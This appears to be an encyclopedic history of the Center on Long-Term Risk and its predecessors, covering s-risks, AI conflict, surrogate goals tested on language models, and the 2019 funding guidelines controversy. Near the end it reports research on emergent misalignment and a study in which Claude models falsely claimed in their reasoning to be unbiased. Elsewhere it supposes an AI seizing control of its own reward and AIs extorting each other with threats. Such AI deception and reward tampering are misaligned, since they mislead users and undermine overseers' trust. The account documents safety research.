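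Althaus and Gloor also thought that optimists were overconfident. Some effective altruists had told them privately that they expected the future to contain a million times more happiness than suffering. Althaus and Gloor agreed that there would probably be more happiness than suffering on average, if equally intense experiences count equally. But they thought a million to one was far too high given how little anyone knows, and pointed out that technology has so far made life worse for farmed animals.

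How much this matters depends on a person's moral exchange rate. If someone thinks it takes ten units of happiness to make up for one unit of suffering, preventing extinction is good by their standard only if the future will contain more than ten times as much happiness as suffering. For someone with a rate of one to one, the future only has to contain more happiness than suffering.

The final premise is that s-risks are neglected. People dislike thinking about horrific outcomes, and they also have a self-interested reason to work on survival or utopia instead. Althaus and Gloor wrote that FRI was the only organisation focused mainly on s-risks, though they acknowledged important contributions from MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. They argued that an additional researcher in such a small field might still find easy improvements. Neglect alone does not show this, since people also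 neglect problems they cannot solve. The neglect has apparently lasted. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Jon Leighton and David Veldran (2026) argue that AI governance has largely overlooked large-scale suffering.

Two publications in 2017 were meant to reach a wider audience. In June, Max Daniel, then FRI's executive director, presented s-risks at a large effective altruism conference in Boston. He defined them as risks of suffering "on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth". Sotala and Gloor used nearly the same definition in the journal *Informatica* and argued that s-risks were comparable to extinction in severity and probability.

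Sotala and Gloor also explained why people without a suffering-focused view should care. A classical utilitarian, who weighs happiness and suffering equally, might accept terrible suffering for a minority if it brought far more happiness to others, but would reject a future in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones across all generations. Defenders of rights would object to beings trapped in torment with no way out. These groups disagree about how much extinction risk to accept to reduce s-risks, so Sotala and Gloor recommended looking first for measures that reduce one without increasing the other.

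### How AI could cause suffering

*Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) had already sorted the possible causes of suffering from AI by how well an AI's builders control it. Even builders with complete control could cause a bad result. They might care only about humans and ignore the suffering of artificial minds, or want to punish people they regard as sinners. They might also give every living person a planet to rule without restrictions, and some of those rulers would be sadists.

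A "near miss" happens when developers try to give an AI good values and almost succeed. For example, an AI might aim to fill the universe with human-like beings in conditions that its programmers believed to be good. If they specified those conditions wrongly, it could create enormous numbers of miserable beings. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no such reason to create anyone.

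An AI outside human control could still cause suffering as a by-product. It might run many robots or subprograms to do research and build factories, and some of these "suffering subroutines" might be able to feel pain. It might also simulate the evolution of life to learn how common aliens are, and the simulated animals could suffer as real ones do. Gloor thought that an AI with an easily satisfied goal, such as protecting one paperclip, could be worse than one whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, because it could spare more resources for simulations and other supporting work. This is plausible but highly speculative.

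Conflict between AIs could also cause suffering. Two AIs that expand through space could meet and fight over resources. Even without a war, an agent that does not care about suffering could extort concessions from one that does by threatening to cause it. A compassionate agent is a better target for this kind of blackmail, so good values alone would not remove the danger.

Most of these scenarios depend on whether software can suffer. FRI's essay *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) asks the reader to imagine an exact computer copy of a human brain in a lifelike robot body. The robot would insist that it was conscious, and it would be hard to justify disbelieving it. The thought experiment supports the view that copied brains could be conscious, but it offers little evidence about whether a subprogram that schedules factory deliveries could be.

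### Johnson's critique

In July 2017, Mike Johnson criticized the theory of mind behind this work in *Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach*. He took that theory mainly from Tomasik's writings. Tomasik held that consciousness is nothing more than certain kinds of information processing, and that we partly choose where to draw its boundaries, as we do with the word "life".

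Johnson replied that an institute cannot make suffering its central concern while denying that there is a fact about what suffers. Tomasik believed that many animals suffer, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist with a similar view of the mind, was confident that they do not. If the theory could not settle whether dogs suffer, Johnson saw no chance of it settling whether AIs do. Daniel answered that the concept of a table is equally vague, yet nobody thinks this prevents us from talking about tables. Johnson thought the comparison failed because FRI wanted to apply the word "suffering" to cases far from its ordinary use.

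Johnson's most serious objection was that what a physical system computes depends on how someone interprets it. With a strange enough interpretation, a person could describe the movements in a shaken bag of popcorn as a program that simulates torture. If no interpretation is objectively correct, there is no answer to whether anyone suffered. Tomasik accepted that computations depend on interpretation but thought some interpretations were more natural than others. This seems a reasonable start, since a real program responds in a regular way when its inputs change and the popcorn does not, but it was not the systematic account Johnson wanted.

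Johnson worked at the Qualia Research Institute, which assumed that a precise mathematical object corresponds to every experience. He admitted that nobody yet knew whether its predictions were right, and noted that much of his criticism also applied to MIRI and other organisations. Daniel's reply shows that vague concepts can be useful. But FRI's proposals for AI safety depended on comparing outcomes by how much suffering they contained, and it still had no agreed way to tell which artificial systems might suffer.

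### Fail-safe measures and cooperation

Most AI safety researchers wanted to make an AI do what its builders intended. Gloor argued that some of them should instead prepare for failure by making AI "fail-safe", so that if control failed, the AI would cause less suffering than it otherwise would have. Avoiding the worst futures might require much less than achieving a good one, which requires the right builders, the right values and a long list of correct technical decisions.

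One proposal was to give an AI a backup goal, simpler and less ambitious than its main goal, that would take over if the main goal failed certain safety tests. Gloor thought it would be difficult to get people with different values to agree on the tests and to make the backup start at the right moment. He also suggested "dummy goals" for early experiments. These would be easy to program and interesting enough for developers to use, and they might make the outcome less bad if an experimental system unexpectedly became superintelligent.

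Gloor also proposed that researchers compare how badly each method of giving an AI values could go wrong, and work first on the safety problems with the worst consequences. He reasoned that partial progress might increase expected suffering, because near misses could be worse than a complete loss of control. He thought reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, might deserve special attention, since such a system could take control of its own reward and then behave like the AI with the single paperclip. He called all these ideas preliminary.

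Cooperation between value systems was a separate line of work, which Tomasik had begun early on. Suppose an AI's goal is to create as many happy simulations as possible, but building them causes some suffering. Gloor thought the AI might be able to prevent most of that suffering while giving up no more than about 15% of the happy simulations. People who want a large, happy future and people who want to prevent suffering could both accept such a compromise and avoid the losses from fighting each other. For the same reason, Althaus and Gloor urged suffering reducers to support efforts to prevent extinction, or at least not to obstruct them.

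In August 2017, Oesterheld took the idea much further in a paper on "multiverse-wide cooperation", which considered agents too far away for any contact. If some of them reason the same way as humans, a human decision to respect their values is evidence that they will respect human values. Each side could then expect to gain from cooperating. The argument requires a very large universe and a disputed theory of rational choice, on which evidence about others' decisions counts even when nobody can influence them.

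*Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* responds to sceptics who doubted that anyone could usefully influence events so far ahead. It argues that nobody needs to predict the distant future in detail, because it is enough to shape a lasting institution that can respond to events, as the framers of the American constitution did. A superintelligent AI would protect its own goals, so its initial goals could have even more lasting effects.

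Some critics also regarded the argument as "Pascalian", meaning that it used enormous stakes to justify acting on a tiny probability. The essay replies that advanced AI and space travel are compatible with known physics. This makes the scenarios worth studying, but it does not show that a small research group in 2016 could make them less likely. Near misses, which Gloor himself warned about, add to the difficulty because well-meant work on AI values could increase the risk it was supposed to reduce.

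## From the foundation to the Center on Long-Term Risk

The Effective Altruism Foundation shrank in 2017, while its researchers at FRI were introducing s-risks to a wider audience. After Mannino left, the new management reviewed the strategy and concluded, according to the foundation's report that year, that it had grown too fast and planned too little in some areas. Its staff fell from about 25 full-time posts to 18.5. About half of the reduction came from making Sentience Politics independent.

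EAF began expanding Sentience Politics abroad in late 2016 but gave this up a few months later. In June 2017 it announced that the project would split. Sentience Politics kept its name and the Swiss ballot initiatives, and Vollmer stayed on its board. Kelly Witwicki and Jacy Reese took over the international research on animal advocacy and continued it as the Sentience Institute, with a $60,000 grant from EAF. EAF liked the result but admitted that the talks had been strenuous and had left both sides uncertain for a long time. EAF kept a smaller project on the suffering of wild animals until January 2019, when it merged with another group to form the Wild Animal Initiative. The gbs left the joint effective altruism project at the end of 2017.

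EAF now called itself a "project incubator" instead of a think tank. Its new vision was a world without extreme suffering, and it gave special attention to preventing s-risks. Within two years it had given up most of its other work. It handed community building in the German-speaking countries to local groups and to two international organisations, including the Centre for Effective Altruism in Britain. It also looked for someone to take over its tax-deduction service. The service passed on about $2.5 million a year, but EAF estimated that donors would have given all but $400,000 anyway. After subtracting expenses and what the staff could have achieved elsewhere, it put the net gain at only $57,851.

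In 2019 the remaining team of six moved from Berlin to London. EAF hoped to find and keep staff more easily there and to work with researchers in London and Oxford. Some supporters disliked the move, and EAF conceded that it had explained the decision carelessly.

### A grant and a set of guidelines

In July 2019 the Open Philanthropy Project, a large American grantmaker, awarded EAF $1 million over two years. EAF's total budget for 2020 was $994,000. In the summer of 2019, EAF's managers were circulating an unpublished document on how to write about the distant future. Simon Knutsson, a doctoral student in philosophy and former FRI researcher, received it on 18 July and criticised it publicly in October.

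Knutsson (2019) quotes a September version of the guidelines, in which EAF asked writers not to promote the view that the future will probably contain more bad than good. EAF recommended discussing practical ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". The request covered personal blogs, social media and scholarly publications. Knutsson understood that EAF required the people it employed or funded to comply. He worked at Stockholm University, but he says EAF essentially told him he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines. Stefan Torges, EAF's co-director, also asked whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of a paper that a journal had already accepted.

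Knutsson suspected that the guidelines were connected to the grant. Nick Beckstead, one of the two people who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, had written a companion set of guidelines and had argued in his doctoral thesis that a long human future would have enormous positive value. Knutsson asked both organisations whether the money had depended on EAF's guidelines. Open Philanthropy said it had nothing to add to its public grant page, and Torges declined to answer.

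When EAF published the guidelines in December, it explained that it wanted to make sure people who came to care about s-risks through its writings would also reject violence. R. N. Smart had raised the danger of violence in his old objection to negative utilitarianism. EAF also hoped to end the mistrust between people working on s-risks and the larger group working on extinction. In *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead asked organisations in the larger group to pay more attention to the concerns of suffering-focused people, and MIRI and several others endorsed the request. A commenter on EAF's *Plans for 2020* still found the trade "a bit asymmetric". EAF accepted that it should have asked for more feedback and published the guidelines sooner.

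Knutsson did not prove that Open Philanthropy made the guidelines a condition of the grant, but EAF linked the two by citing the grant as an example of the interest it expected the guidelines to attract from major funders. The fear of violence was reasonable, and so was the advice to mention opposing arguments. Discouraging researchers from stating a conclusion is harder to defend, especially when the organisation also decides who gets money. EAF's own grant fund made six grants worth $221,306 in 2019 and had another $600,000 to spend.

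### The new name

On 6 March 2020 the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) announced that FRI had taken this name and that the group would stop using the EAF brand. It called the name FRI "confusing and grandiose", and outsiders had given it similar feedback. British law protects the word "institute", which also didn't suit such a small research group. The word suggested that the group mainly produced academic papers, but it also made grants, ran workshops and gave career advice.

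The name Effective Altruism Foundation no longer fit, because the group had chosen it to coordinate the movement in the German-speaking countries and had since stopped doing so. People in Britain could also easily confuse it with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The legal entities kept the name to save work.

The team and its supporters had considered more than 600 ideas for the name. They left out "suffering" because academics tended to associate the word with charity or activism for present-day causes. They put it in the tagline and mission statement. The new name is more modest but also vaguer. Many people would take "long-term risk" to mean extinction, which Althaus and Gloor had tried to distinguish from s-risks.

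### From a list of risks to AI conflict

By 2019 the group was concentrating on one of the dangers described in FRI's early papers, conflict between advanced AI systems. Jesse Clifton, a doctoral student in statistics who became research director, set out the programme in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that s-risks could come from malice, accidents or conflict, and that those from conflict were among the most important, most neglected and easiest to reduce. He worried most about powerful agents making threats against people with altruistic values.

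The new subject made it easier to work with outsiders, because game theorists and computer scientists already studied bargaining and could contribute without holding suffering-focused views. In May 2019, 21 researchers, including some from DeepMind and OpenAI, attended a workshop near San Francisco. But EAF published less research that year than it had planned.

Even two very capable AIs could end up in a conflict that neither wants. In its research agenda of April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may commit before they discover that the demands add up to 120%.

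### Surrogate goals

Surrogate goals are one way to make such conflicts less harmful. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains surrogate goals with a business dispute. Bob lets an AI agent make decisions for him. Alice tells the agent that unless Bob leaves the local market, she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Bob can prepare by making his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same and is just as likely to work, but Bob loses nothing if she carries it out.

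Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000, his agent gives in to 60% of such threats, and Alice carries out the other 40%. These numbers are invented. Bob then loses an average of $400 per threat to the advertisements, in addition to whatever he loses by giving in. With the surrogate goal, Alice still gets her way 60% of the time and still spends $100 the other 40% of the time, but Bob no longer loses the $400.

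Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer later generalised the idea as "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how agents bargain that make all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. In another version, the agents agree to simulate a war and accept its result instead of fighting. Nobody has to decide what a fair deal would be, which helps because even advanced AIs might disagree about that. A policy of never giving in to threats would also protect Bob, but it would leave Alice worse off.

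In Bob's case, Alice has no reason to switch, because both threats work equally well for her. Bob could give her one by making the agent care slightly more about burnt money, or give in less often to the original kind of threat. But if Alice failed to understand the surrogate goal and threatened him with advertisements anyway, the second method would make her more likely to run the advertisements. Alice also has to believe that the agent has the new goal. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* added that the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each threat is.

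A harder problem is that Bob might tell his agent to demand more if a failed negotiation no longer hurts him. Alice might expect this and refuse to go along. CLR's researchers think Bob may have to adopt the surrogate goal before he makes any other bargaining commitments. They are still working out exactly what Alice would need to know about his demands.

CLR expects advanced AIs to use such methods by default, but fears that earlier decisions could rule them out. For example, a developer might adopt the sensible safety rule that an AI can't change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal.

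### Testing the idea on language models

Oesterheld and colleagues, with partial funding from CLR, tested whether language models could treat a surrogate threat like an ordinary one. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys an entry in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of money. A third version of each scenario contained a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on pineapple pizzas.

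The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often each model gave in. They had to tell the models to ignore pointless threats, because even strong models had often given in to these as readily as to real threats.

The simplest method was a prompt that explained the surrogate goal. Another was fine-tuning, or further training on examples, for which the researchers used 69 scenarios and kept 32 for testing. The third method split the task into separate conversations. The model first decided whether a text contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote it as an ordinary one, then answered the rewritten version without seeing the original. In the fourth, the researchers also trained a model specifically to do the rewriting.

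Fine-tuning and the split method both worked much better than the simple prompt. One exception was GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that the split method produced usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The researchers also didn't want the agent to try to stop people from burning money wherever it happened, for instance in an art installation. They checked this with 1,216 scenarios that contained no threats. The split method changed the probability of intervening by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9 points. The simple prompt changed it by slightly more than 5 points when the models reasoned step by step, and by more than 10 when they did not.

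The models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were already old when the paper appeared, so newer ones might do better with a simple prompt. More importantly, the experiment tested only the target of the threat, who could give in or refuse. It did not test whether a real opponent would believe in the surrogate goal and threaten that instead.

### Doubts and new leaders

Clifton, who had become CLR's executive director, stepped down in January 2025 because he no longer expected its work to reduce s-risks. He wrote in the announcement (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025) that he had become increasingly convinced that "we are clueless about the sign" of such work, meaning that nobody can tell whether it will reduce or increase suffering. The three other researchers on his conceptual team had come to a similar view, but the remaining staff and the board had not. Clifton moved part-time to the grantmaker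 Polaris Ventures to lead its animal welfare work.

His successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, agreed that long-term effects are hard to predict and that the outcomes CLR wants to prevent are unlikely, but they thought the work should continue. The announcement did not explain why Clifton's argument failed. CLR has since worked on ways to judge whether a measure would reliably reduce s-risks or might make them worse. Much of this research is unpublished, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether it answers his argument. Anthony DiGiovanni, one of the three researchers who shared Clifton's doubts, now leads the work on safe Pareto improvements.

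CLR's other main subject is the personalities, or "personas", that language models acquire in training. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* describes the organisation's part in discovering emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes malicious in general. CLR's researchers later found that this can happen even when the training examples show no bad behaviour. They also led work on "inoculation prompting", in which developers ask for an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it unasked later. They are especially worried about malicious AIs because these might cause suffering deliberately.

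In July 2026 a CLR researcher, Niels Warncke, contributed to *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a study led by another organisation, Truthful AI. It found that models' own values influence the information they give, often without the user being able to tell. When asked for rough numerical estimates, Claude models falsely claimed in their written reasoning to be unbiased, while Qwen models explained how their values had biased the answers. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) says that the group has since narrowed its persona research to malevolent personas, and that a staff shortage is holding back its work on safe Pareto improvements.

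Taylor left her post in August 2025, and Cook now runs the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) alone as managing director. CLR lists nine staff and four research affiliates. Several people from the earlier organisations remain involved. Daniel, Baumann, Torges and Clifton are among the six trustees, and Tomasik, Vollmer and Oesterheld are advisers.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) lists its funders in *Transparency* as individual donors and four institutions: Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Community Foundation Ireland and Macroscopic Ventures, which Vollmer co-founded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given CLR more than $1.2 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk*. CLR had to cut its budget significantly in 2023 because of a funding shortfall. It sought $400,000 to expand in 2026 while keeping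 a year's reserves.

### The end of the foundation

EAF continued to exist after most of its work had ended. At the end of 2021, CLR's operations moved to an independent charity registered in England and Wales, and in 2022 the Swiss foundation's largest programme was supporting its former project. EAF entered liquidation on 16 December 2024, with Althaus as president and Daniel Kestenholz as liquidator. It ceased operations in 2025, and its German sister association in Berlin was also inactive by that year.
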